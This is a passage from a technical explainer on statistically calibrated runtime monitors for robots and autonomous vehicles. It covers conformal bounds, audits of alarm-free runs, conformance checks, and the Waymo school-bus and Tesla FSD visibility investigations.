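For the pendulum, the monitor flagged about 1,000 predictions to catch 144 errors, so roughly six in seven of the flagged predictions were correct. A robot that stopped at every flag would stop often, and one that consulted a slower checker would have to wait for the result. The network takes less than a microsecond per prediction, and computing the uncertainty values takes 0.3 to 2 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a monitor that runs ten times a second. When Cairoli and colleagues retrained the two-step monitors on additional examples that the first versions had flagged, the average share of flagged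 predictions fell from 9% to 6%.

All the labels came from simulations in which a given state always leads to the same future. None of the six systems includes people, whose next movements are much harder to predict from their current position and speed. The main tests also used independent sequences, whereas a monitor in service receives overlapping stretches of the same run. For a second data set, the team cut 100 overlapping sequences from each simulated run. Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't apply to overlapping sequences, although the team reports that coverage stayed close to its target. The second set's 85,000 calibration sequences came from only 850 starting states, so they hold less information than 85,000 independent sequences would.

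### Predicting the path first

A network that predicts a verdict works for one specification. If the warehouse adds a speed limit near the loading bay, the engineer has to relabel the examples and train the network again. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) avoid retraining for each new specification in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* by predicting the robot's path and evaluating the formula on it. Their predictor is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It takes the run so far and predicts the state at each later moment until the end of the period the formula covers. A program joins the observed and predicted parts and calculates the robustness of the whole run.

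In the *direct* method, the engineer applies the same predictor to the calibration runs and computes a one-sided conformal bound *C* from the signed errors in robustness. The monitor passes a run only if its predicted robustness exceeds *C*. If *C* is 0.15 m, the monitor raises an alarm for a warehouse run with a predicted robustness of 0.12 m.

The *indirect* method instead bounds the error in the predicted states, separately for each future moment, and then evaluates the formula on the worst states within those bounds. Suppose the robot is predicted to be 1.4 m from a person in half a second and 0.7 m away in three seconds, and the person's predicted position relative to the robot could be off by 0.05 m and 0.30 m respectively. The worst-case gaps are then 1.35 m and 0.40 m, so the monitor raises an alarm. It also shows when and with whom the robot is likely to come too close, whereas the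 direct method gives only one number for the whole formula.

This extra information requires many more calibration runs, because Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted error rate equally among the future moments, much as Geng and colleagues divided theirs among regions. A five-second warehouse forecast at ten moments a second covers 50 moments, so an overall error rate of 5% leaves 0.1% for each. That requires at least 999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

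They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, with 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. At one fixed moment in each run, the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above a set altitude for the next two seconds, or 200 time steps. The direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the intended 95%. The indirect method gave lower, more cautious estimates of robustness, partly because splitting the error rate 200 ways makes the bound for each step the largest of the 5,680 calibration errors.

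With either method, no F-16 run that the monitor passed went on to violate the requirement. Lindemann and colleagues report this as success in 100 of 100 runs, but that count includes any runs the monitor did not pass, so it does not measure false alarms. They also tested the direct method on two controllers that kept a simulated car in its lane through a long bend, using 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs for each. The bound for the requirement to stay within 2.25 m of the lane's centre held in 95 of the 100 test runs with each controller. With one of the controllers, the monitor passed a run that then violated the requirement.

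*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the states without splitting the error rate. The method divides the error at each moment by the largest error seen at that moment in a separate set of runs, and keeps only the largest of these ratios for each calibration run. One bound on this ratio then covers every moment, so 19 calibration runs are enough for a 5% error rate. Finding the worst state can still be slow. For a complicated formula about simulated drones, this method took 3.1 seconds per run with five drones and 7.8 seconds with ten, not counting the prediction itself. The direct method took less than 0.1 seconds in both cases. A variant that bounds each condition in the formula, rather than each state, took 0.09 and 0.19 seconds and still showed which condition was at risk. The warehouse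 distance rule would be fast to check with either version, because finding its worst case only takes a subtraction.

### When the specification changes

Both methods can keep their path predictor when the specification changes, but only the bounds on states carry over in every case. If the predicted states stay within their bounds, the worst-case calculation is right for any formula about those states, including one written later. The direct bound applies only to a particular formula, so the engineer has to score the stored calibration runs against the new formula and recalculate *C*, which needs no new runs or training.

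Some rule changes don't require a new *C*. If the operator raises the minimum distance from 0.5 m to 0.8 m, the predicted and true margins for the distance rule both fall by 0.3 m, so their difference and *C* stay the same. A rule that the robot must slow down within two seconds of seeing a person does require a new *C*, because it depends on errors in predicted speed and timing that didn't affect the distance rule.

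A warehouse may also switch rules during the day, for example by requiring more distance while visitors are present. If there are four rules, bounds on the states hold for all of them at once with the original 5% error rate. With direct bounds, the engineer has to divide the 5% among the rules, which raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 79.

### A probability of violation

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates the probability that a robot will violate its specification within a set number of steps. Unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, this estimate distinguishes a robot slightly at risk of a violation from one almost certain to commit one. The monitor uses a *hidden Markov model*, which consists of a list of states, the probability of moving from each state to every other, and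 the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor receives only the readings and uses them to calculate how likely each state is.

With limited data, the engineer knows the transition probabilities only approximately. Skurka and colleagues' model therefore gives a lower and an upper limit for each one, and the monitor reports the highest risk possible within those limits.

Suppose a person has walked behind a shelf in the warehouse. From earlier runs, the engineer estimates that between 10% and 30% of people in this position step out into the robot's path, and that a violation follows if they do. The camera detects a person in the path 80% of the time, and reports one who isn't there 5% of the time. It now reports nobody. At the upper limit, the risk is

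(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.083

and at the lower limit it is 0.023. The monitor reports 8.3%.

The operator can then set the alarm threshold by weighing violations against needless stops. If they consider a violation 20 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1/20, or 5%. The robot in this example stops, although stopping would not be worthwhile if the true risk were at the lower limit. More data would bring the limits closer together and avoid some of these stops.

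The learning program starts with wide limits and narrows them as it counts transitions in simulated runs. After each round, a test finds the parts of the model that leave the monitor's decisions most uncertain, and the program refines those next. Skurka and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal model as the number of refinements grows. They report that, with the same amount of data, monitors trained directly on sensor data did not match the safety and accuracy of their monitors on a set of autonomy benchmarks.

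They also prove that the reported risk is never lower than what the best possible monitor would report from the same sensor readings. The proof requires the true probabilities to lie within the limits, which a finite number of runs can't ensure. It also requires the states to include everything that affects what happens next. If people are more likely to step out from behind the shelf at the end of a shift, and the states don't include the time of day, the monitor will underestimate the risk then. Even the best possible monitor can be wrong about a particular run, because the readings may not show where the person is.

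### False alarms per moment and per run

Suppose a monitor outputs a danger score ten times a second, and an engineer sets the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the moments in conforming runs exceed it. A 60-second run has 600 moments, so a conforming run contains 30 false alarms on average. How many runs are affected depends on how the alarms cluster. They could affect every conforming run, if each has one three-second burst, or only 5% of them, if the alarms fill a few runs completely. The operator cares about the rate per run, because a single alarm can stop the robot.

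To control the false-alarm rate per run, the engineer takes the highest score from each conforming calibration run and uses these scores to set the threshold. With 99 runs and a permitted rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. At most 5% of new conforming runs from the same distribution will raise an alarm at any point. For a robot that makes 500 runs a day, that could mean 25 needless stops a day. Limiting them to one a day requires a rate of 0.2% and at least 499 calibration runs.

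The same distinction applies to the direct method, whose bound holds at one fixed moment. A monitor that repeats the prediction ten times a second has 600 chances to be wrong in a minute. To cover them all, the engineer can calculate the prediction error at every moment of each calibration run and keep the largest error from each run.

### What successful runs can't calibrate

A threshold set only on conforming runs limits false alarms but does not limit missed violations, because violating runs have no influence on it. For example, a monitor could draw one random score for each run. With the threshold at the 95th smallest of 99 scores from conforming runs, it would raise an alarm in 5% of conforming runs, as guaranteed, but would miss 95% of violating runs.

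Calibrating on a mixture of conforming and violating runs doesn't solve the problem if violations are rare. The direct method's 5% error rate is an average over all runs, like the coverage in the earlier narrow-aisle example. If 4% of the warehouse robot's runs violate the specification, the monitor could miss every violation and still stay within the 5% error rate.

To limit missed violations, the engineer must calibrate the alarm threshold on violating runs. For each run, the engineer takes the highest danger score up to the last moment when braking would still have prevented the violation. With 19 such runs, the lowest of these scores can serve as the threshold. By the same ranking argument as for prediction errors, a new violating run then has at most a 5% chance of triggering no alarm in time. In their tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating classifiers with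 a separate calibration set for each label, because the error rate is otherwise usually higher on the rarer label.

| Calibration runs | Value taken from each run | What the monitor then promises for similar runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming runs | The score at a random moment | An alarm at no more than 5% of moments in conforming runs |
| Conforming runs | The highest score | An alarm in no more than 5% of conforming runs |
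| Violating runs | The highest score while braking could still help | No timely alarm in at most 5% of violating runs |
| All runs | How far the predicted robustness exceeds the true one | An overestimate larger than *C* in at most 5% of runs |

The guarantees on false alarms and missed violations can conflict. Suppose keeping false alarms below 5% requires a threshold of at least 0.62, and keeping missed violations below 5% requires one of at most 0.40. No threshold meets both requirements, so the engineer has to accept more errors of one kind or find a score that better separates conforming runs from violating ones.

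Violating runs are also hard to collect once the monitor controls the brakes. If the robot stops after an alarm, nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have come too close. The engineer can instead run trials with a dummy on wheels and record the alarms without letting them stop the robot. The guarantee about missed violations then holds for encounters like the staged ones, which may be easier to predict than real ones.

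### Policies that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action* policy is built on a vision-language model and turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Users can give it a task that has no specification, so a monitor may have no formula to evaluate. A failure detector for such a policy outputs a score that should rise when an attempt is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025), *SAFECAST* (2026), *FailureSpot* (2026) and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) address failures on tasks absent from training.

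For new tasks, the number of tasks in the calibration set matters more than the number of runs. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold using 50 successful runs of each of seven tasks. This limits false alarms in new runs of the same seven tasks, in the same proportions. But an eighth task may involve slower or more hesitant movements that raise the score throughout every successful run. Even if all eight tasks were drawn at random from the same source, the eighth would have a one-in-eight chance of producing the highest typical score. A 5% limit on false alarms for a new task therefore requires at least 19 calibration tasks, however many runs of each the engineer adds.

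A task that is new to the detector may be one that the policy was trained on thousands of times. The policy may fail differently on such a task than on one that is new to both, so a test should report the two cases separately.

A detector's accuracy at the end of a run can be misleading too. If successful runs stop as soon as the task is done and failed runs continue to a time limit, a detector can recognise failures from the elapsed time alone. It would look accurate but raise alarms too late to prevent the failures. A better test counts only alarms raised before the failure becomes unavoidable, such as before a gripper drops a cup. A later alarm can alert the operator to clean up, but a learned judge could provide the same information from the recording.

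### Allowing for changed conditions

All these thresholds depend on new runs resembling the calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the two distributions differ, up to a stated limit. One measure they use is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is at most 2 percentage points, anything that happens in 3% of calibration runs happens in at most 5% of new ones.

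This suggests the correction. To keep large errors below 5% in the new conditions, the engineer chooses a bound that only 3% of errors exceeded in the old ones. With *n* calibration runs, a permitted error rate ε and an assumed largest distance *r*, the bound is the calibration error at position

(*n* + 1)(1 − ε + *r*), rounded up

in the sorted list. With *r* at zero, this is the ordinary conformal bound. Suppose the warehouse engineer has 500 calibration runs, a permitted error rate of 5%, and prediction errors that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.055 m:

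| Assumed largest distance | Position in the sorted list | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 476th | 0.09 m |
| 2 points | 486th | 0.10 m |
| 4 points | 496th | 0.13 m |
| 5 points or more | Beyond the end of the list | Infinite |

A run with a predicted margin of 0.12 m passes in the first two cases and raises an alarm in the others. The bound becomes infinite when the assumed distance reaches the permitted error rate of 5%, because 5% of the new runs could then be unlike any earlier run and have errors of any size.

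Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated swarm of five drones flying between obstacles. They calibrated the monitor at a reference speed of 6 and tested it at 5.9, with a permitted error rate of 20%. The estimated distance was 0.172, so a speed change of less than 2% took up most of the permitted error rate. With 500 calibration runs, the correction moved the bound from the 401st smallest error to the 487th. Over 50 repetitions, the corrected bound's coverage centred above the intended 80%. For a more complicated formula that also covered communication between the drones, the uncorrected bound's coverage was below the intended level.

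Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance between the two conditions using runs from each, including 500 at the new speed. An engineer with that many runs at the new speed doesn't need the correction, because four are enough for an ordinary conformal bound with a 20% error rate. Zhao and colleagues explain that they made the estimate to validate their method, and that in practice the distance is often unknown and acts as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. The guarantee then depends on how well the engineer can justify the chosen setting.

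The distance also depends on what the engineer compares. In another test, Zhao and colleagues took a single F-16 flight and added random noise to the altitude at each time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the old conditions and 3.5 feet in the new ones. They estimated a distance of 0.142 between the two distributions of prediction errors. But the distance between the full altitude records is at least 0.46, because small differences add up over more than 100 steps. With a limit that large, the bound would have been infinite at their error rate of 20%. Comparing only the prediction errors is valid and gives a much tighter bound, but the engineer can't know those errors without runs from the new conditions.

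The correction helps little with the warehouse robot's worn wheels. At 0.5 m/s, the wear adds only 0.03 m to the stopping distance. If this raises every prediction error by 0.03 m, the distance between the old and new error distributions is about 21 percentage points, far more than the 5 that the permitted error rate allows. The engineer would do better to measure the stopping distance in a few braking tests and subtract the extra 0.03 m from each predicted margin. The correction is better suited to a change that affects only a few runs, such as a new type of forklift that appears in 2% of them, if the operator can show from traffic records that the share stays that low.

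## Finding the errors that no alarm reveals

An operator can correct a monitor for worn wheels or a new type of forklift only after noticing the change. In service, people mostly look at the alarms, and a monitor that has stopped detecting violations raises fewer of them. After a month with hardly any alarms, the warehouse operator can't tell whether the robot is keeping its distance or the monitor is missing violations.

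### Runs that nobody watches

Suppose that the robot completes 100,000 runs without an alarm and 500 with one. People watch the recordings of the 500 and find 100 violations, so the operator knows that one alarm in five is justified. But the share of violations that the monitor misses also depends on the 100,000 runs that nobody watched. If those contain 50 violations, the monitor misses 50 out of 150, or a third, and the operator can't learn this from the alarms alone.

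Retraining the monitor on the watched runs can make it worse, because those runs include 400 false alarms but no violations that the monitor missed. The retrained monitor will probably raise fewer false alarms, which looks like progress even if it also misses more violations.

An audit avoids this bias because people label a random sample of the alarm-free runs. If a share *r* of these runs are missed violations, an audit of *n* runs finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 1 in 2,000, an audit of 300 runs finds one with probability 14%. Raising this to 95% takes about 6,000 runs, or 100 hours of watching at one minute per run.

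The operator can save most of that time by knowing where to look. Suppose 5% of the runs pass a loading bay where shelves block the view, and these runs contain 80% of the missed violations:

| Runs to audit | Number of runs | Missed violations | Rate | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alarm-free runs | 100,000 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| Runs past the loading bay | 5,000 | 40 | 1 in 125 | About 370 |
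| All other runs | 95,000 | 10 | 1 in 9,500 | More than 24,000 |

The engineer has to choose the group using something other than the surrogate, such as the floor plan, the time of day or workers' complaints. Auditing the 5,000 runs with the lowest predicted margins can find violations where the prediction was slightly too high, but not a violation with a predicted margin of 0.40 m, which would be among the runs that look safest. If the predictions were unrelated to the missed violations, those 5,000 runs would contain two or three of the 50, and 370 audits would find one about 17% of the time, the same as 370 audits of runs chosen at random. If the surrogate predicted comfortable margins for nearly all the missed violations, the 5,000 runs might contain only one, and 370 audits would find it 7% of the time.

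Even a well-chosen group can't replace the random sample. Suppose auditors watch 370 runs past the loading bay and find three violations, then watch 300 of the other runs and find none. Each audited run past the bay represents about 13.5 runs, so they would estimate about 41 missed violations there. For the other 95,000 runs, finding no violations in 300 only rules out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above about 1%, so there could still be as many as 940 missed violations.

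These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every violation. If they recognise 80%, they need 7,500 audits instead of 6,000. The auditors also need evidence that the monitor didn't have, such as footage from a ceiling camera, because a person who was outside the robot's view will be missing from its recording too. But more cameras mean more footage of workers. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between detection and privacy, since methods that protect privacy can make a detector less effective.

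### When an intervention removes the evidence

Once a monitor can stop the robot, correct and needless alarms produce the same log, which shows a stationary robot and nobody within 0.5 m. This can be a problem for an engineer who retrains the predictor on logs from deployed robots, but the staged trials described in the previous section avoid it.

For example, the monitor might raise 100 alarms at one crossing, where 40 of the encounters would have ended in violations if the robot had not stopped. The robot stops every time, so the log contains 100 conforming runs. A predictor trained on these runs will classify the crossing as safe, so the monitor will no longer raise alarms there and the robot will begin to commit violations. To prevent this, the engineer should record the outcome after an intervention as unknown instead of conforming.

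When a violation would harm nobody, the operator can ignore some alarms at random to see whether the predicted violation occurs. Suppose the robot changes its route whenever the monitor predicts that it will miss its docking deadline. The operator could have it keep to its original route after one alarm in ten. If it arrives late in 12 of 20 such runs, about 60% of these alarms are correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%.

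For the distance requirement, a simulator can continue the run from the moment of the alarm, using the commands the policy would have sent. The result is only as reliable as the simulator. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, gave this kind of estimate after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its peer-reviewed model showed an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. No recording can confirm the 14 mph figure, because that collision never happened.

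People near a robot can hide its errors too. Workers who know that the warehouse robot brakes late may step aside early, and the log then shows a gap of 0.8 m. A program can look for such cases by extending each person's path from just before they changed course and calculating how close the robot would have come.

*Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Cyber-Physical Systems using Statistical Conformance* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023) describes a cartridge fault in an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin automatically. The fault held back insulin but left no trace in the pump's log. Users noticed only that their glucose was high and gave themselves a correction dose, sometimes by entering a meal they hadn't eaten. The doses could then build up and push their glucose dangerously low.

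### One cause behind both failures

A monitor gives little protection if it fails whenever the robot does. Suppose glare blinds the warehouse robot's camera in 1% of encounters with people, and the monitor uses the same camera. In the other encounters, the robot and the monitor each miss the person 0.1% of the time, independently. Overall, each misses the person in about 1.1% of encounters, and both miss in about one encounter in 100. An engineer who assumed that their failures were independent would multiply the two miss rates and expect both to miss in only about one encounter in 8,300.

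The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, is examining a similar problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed a *degradation detection system*, which should warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

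Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. In poor visibility, then, both the driving system and the system that should have warned the driver failed. Tesla has since updated the detector, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. The investigation is still open and covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* (2026).

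A policy and its monitor can fail together even if they use separate sensors. If they use the same pretrained vision model, both may fail to distinguish a person in dark overalls from a dark shelf. Two different models may also both fail to recognize people in wheelchairs if neither was trained on images of them.

An engineer can test for shared causes of failure by creating them. The warehouse team could shine a lamp into the camera, raise dust or dress a dummy in dark overalls, then count how often the monitor fails when the robot does. If the monitor misses 2% of all staged encounters but 15 of the 20 in which the robot missed the dummy, the two failures are clearly related. To count these misses, the team needs separate evidence of the dummy's position, such as a ceiling camera or marks on the floor.

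The timing of the warning also matters. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility conditions its system cannot recognise. For those it does recognise, the agency asked how much time passes between the obstruction's appearance, its detection and the alert. The warehouse team could record the same intervals for each staged condition and compare them with the robot's stopping time.

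### An update, a rare setting and a missing requirement

If a team updates the robot but keeps the old surrogate, the check may pass behaviour that did not exist when the surrogate was fitted. This can happen even if the update seems unrelated to the requirement.

Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the new predictions sometimes caused the feature to treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

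Engineers can look for such effects by running the old and new software on the same recorded encounters. This takes few labels, because people need to review only the cases in which the robot's decision changes. Engineers can also check whether a surrogate's old error bound still holds. If a 95% bound is still valid after an update, there is only a 1.6% chance that four or more of 20 new runs will exceed it, so that many can be treated as a warning. If the share of runs exceeding the bound rose to 30%, this test would detect the change about nine times in ten, but it would detect a rise to 10% only about 13% of the time.

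Comparing versions also requires a fixed standard for what counts as worse. Tesla's internal documents frequently use the term "regressions" when describing system performance, and NHTSA asked how the company defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and how different versions compared.

The school-bus failures were hard to see in overall figures. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Waymo linked 12 citations, issued over about seven weeks in autumn 2025, to the failures. At 2,000 encounters a week, fewer than one in 1,000 would have led to a citation. But if the cars wrongly concluded that they were blocking the bus in only 100 of those encounters, the citation rate in that situation would be 12%. The narrow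 warehouse aisle described earlier had the same problem.

Waymo found the cause by investigating an increase in one type of event, cars passing a school bus with its stop arm out. A warehouse team could similarly track the violation rate separately for each aisle, type of encounter and software version. With many categories, some rates will rise by chance, so the team should confirm any increase with new runs before acting on it.

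The case also shows that a specification can leave out a harm. According to Waymo's recall report, the behaviour caused no collisions. A check for collisions alone would have passed all these encounters, even though the cars were driving past a bus that children might have been leaving or boarding. In the warehouse, a robot could keep its distance from everyone and still park in front of a fire exit. An auditor checking only the written requirements wouldn't report this, so in some audits, auditors should look for anything that went wrong. Workers' complaints are useful too, especially those that match no existing requirement.

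### Evidence from outside the system

Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September 2025, about a week after the company broadly deployed the release. Its engineers recognised the pattern in October, so the error was found fairly quickly. However, NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

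Cameras mounted on school buses provided independent evidence, recording 23 violations in Austin, Texas, by late January 2026. The school district told Blad that violations had continued after Waymo's recall. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations, but the district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the update.

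The problem persisted for much longer. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. The figures don't show whether the rate of violations per encounter rose or fell, so the update may have helped, as Waymo says, without ending the violations.

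At least one later incident happened differently. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence from video evidence but does not determine the cause.

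For audits, the incident shows that a person's answer can be wrong too. If a team used such answers as training labels, this one would train the model to treat the bus's signals as off. The same violation can also still happen through another cause after one is fixed, so a team should test for the violation itself as well as for the cause it has removed. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those came before the August release, that release can't have been the only cause.

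### Checking that the model still fits the robot

Finding missed violations is hard because it requires labels, but every run provides some evidence of whether the model is outdated. If the model predicts the robot's next position, engineers can compare that prediction with the position the robot reaches a moment later. They can therefore look for a change in the robot before it causes a violation.

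Comparisons of this kind are called *conformance checks*. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, distinguish *conformance checking*, which compares existing observations with a model, from *conformance testing*, which also has to produce enough observations to justify trusting the model. The purpose is to carry a result over from the model to the real system:

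(the robot conforms to the model) **and** (the model meets the specification) ⟹ the robot meets the specification

If the robot conforms to the model, a requirement proved for the model also holds for the robot, but only if the definition of conformance is strict enough for that requirement. A single recorded run that the model doesn't allow shows that the robot doesn't conform. Runs that match the model increase confidence, but no finite number of them proves conformance. Loosening the model makes more runs match, but can leave it too permissive to prove the requirement. For example, a warehouse model that allowed any stopping distance from 0.5 m to 5 m would fit almost every run, but an engineer couldn't use it to show that the robot keeps the required distance.

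*Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models* (2025) describes a program that uses conformal prediction to check its predictions. The program compares each new prediction error with a threshold set for a 10% failure probability. When the error exceeds the threshold, the program switches to a model based on physical laws and fits it to the new data. In a test on a spring, this model predicted the later motion better than a neural network and an ordinary Gaussian process trained on the same data.

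With a 10% threshold, though, about one ordinary run in ten will raise a flag, or about 50 of the warehouse robot's 500 daily runs. The operator should therefore watch the daily number of flags rather than react to each one. If the runs are independent, the count will usually stay between about 37 and 63, so a rise to 100 would be a clear sign that the model no longer fits.

#### Coefficients with a physical meaning

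A change in the robot may be easier to see in a model's coefficients than in the robot's behaviour. Suppose the warehouse robot usually passes people at 0.5 m/s. If its braking rate drops from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², it needs only 0.03 m more to stop. The margins vary between encounters with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, so the average over 25 encounters has a standard error of 0.02 m, and a 0.03 m drop in that average could easily be due to chance.

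The engineer can instead calculate the braking rate from the robot's speed and stopping distance at each stop. If these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², their average over 25 stops has a standard error of 0.02 m/s², a tenth of the 0.2 m/s² drop. The fault is then obvious before anyone sends the robot past people at 1.5 m/s, where it would need an extra 0.28 m to stop. A heavier load could also reduce the braking rate, so the engineer should compare stops with similar loads.

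Maity and colleagues used this approach to detect the insulin cartridge fault. They built a neural network whose connections follow a standard set of equations for glucose and insulin. Fitting the network to a recording gives seven coefficients, which a program compares with their normal values. The STL requirement applies to the coefficients instead of the glucose level.

In six simulated test runs without a fault, no coefficient was more than 10% from its normal value. In five runs with a cartridge fault, the coefficient that changed most was 36% to 44% from normal. Adding an invented meal to the fault gave changes of 28% to 59%. The method detected all ten faulty cases, including a cartridge fault in which glucose stayed within its specified limits.

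Maity and colleagues set their alarm limits for 95% confidence using six calibration runs, but conformal prediction needs at least 19 for that level. The gap between normal and faulty runs was large enough that a somewhat different limit would have given the same result. More importantly, all ten faulty cases were simulated with the same insulin dose and meal, so they don't show how often the method would raise false alarms in daily use. *Statistical Conformance Checking of Aviation Cyber-Physical Systems by Mining Physics Guided Models* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to aircraft, where a faulty angle-of-attack sensor can mislead an automatic pitch-correction system.

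A fault can also disturb the relationship between signals while each one stays in its normal range. *PIA* (2026) uses such relationships to detect when an attacker has replaced some of an industrial plant's sensor readings with plausible ones. A language-model agent writes the detection program from a description of the plant and a record of normal operation, without examples of attacks. In the warehouse, the wheel sensors might measure 1.0 m/s while the laser scanner shows the shelves passing at 0.9 m/s. Both speeds are normal, but the difference suggests that the wheels are slipping.

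#### A separate verdict for leaving the model

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, combine a conformance check with a predictive monitor. The model isn't learned. Engineers write it during design in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation that describes which events may follow one another. At each event in a run, the monitor gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
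|---|---|
| Rejected | The model does not allow this sequence of events |
| True | Every continuation that the model allows meets the requirement |
| False | Every continuation that the model allows violates the requirement |
| Inconclusive | Some allowed continuations meet the requirement and others violate it |

"Rejected" means that the robot has done something outside the model, so the model's predictions are no longer justified. The robot may not have violated the requirement. Without this verdict, a monitor could keep predicting a safe outcome for a robot that no longer behaves as the model assumes.

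Ferrando and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. If the rover measures high radiation, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. After such a reading, the monitor determined two events before the abort that the rover could not complete its mission. In a normal mission, which ended at the 25th event, it determined at the 17th that the rover would visit every inspection point. When the rover continued despite a high reading, the monitor rejected the run at the first forbidden event, with no advance warning.

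The monitor took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event for the rover, but the time rises quickly for larger models. With artificial models of 200 densely connected states, it took about 700 milliseconds per event, after about six and a half minutes of preparation. The conformance check took less than a millisecond, so nearly all of the time per event went into prediction.

A CSP model of the warehouse robot could require it to slow down after detecting a person and to speed up only once the path is clear. If the robot sped up too early, the monitor would reject the run. But a robot with worn wheels would go through the same events in the same order as one with good wheels and stop too late. The operator would need the braking coefficient to detect that. Neither the monitor nor the coefficient would reveal a requirement that nobody had written down.

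### What reaches a regulator

In the United States, a Standing General Order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. After the crash in Santa Monica, Waymo informed the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order does not require companies to report that a vehicle drove past a school bus without hitting anyone, because that is not a crash. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, its file listed one incident from the media and none from the manufacturer.

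Manufacturers must also file a recall report when they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus behaviour in October 2025, its safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed the report on 10 December. During an investigation, NHTSA can demand further records, including test results and videos. In Europe, EU Regulation 2022/1426 and UNECE Regulation No. 157, both described earlier, also require manufacturers to monitor approved vehicles in use and report safety-critical events to the authorities.

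Reporting rules depend on companies recognising the events they have to report. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the following day. NHTSA's summary doesn't explain the delay.

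The American reports start from a crash, a complaint or a suspected defect, so they don't supply the random sample of uneventful runs that an audit needs. They also apply to road vehicles, so a warehouse operator would have to set up its own audits and decide which events to report to the robot's supplier. Useful triggers would include a software update, a rise in conformance flags and any violation found in an alarm-free run.

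Neither the Tesla nor the Waymo case closely matches a learned surrogate that approves violations without anyone noticing. NHTSA's documents don't state whether Tesla's degradation detector is a learned model, and crashes revealed its failures. Waymo's error was in the predictions its cars used to drive, and its own monitoring detected an early event. A surrogate that approved harmless-looking violations for months would give nobody a reason to file a report, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such errors are rare.
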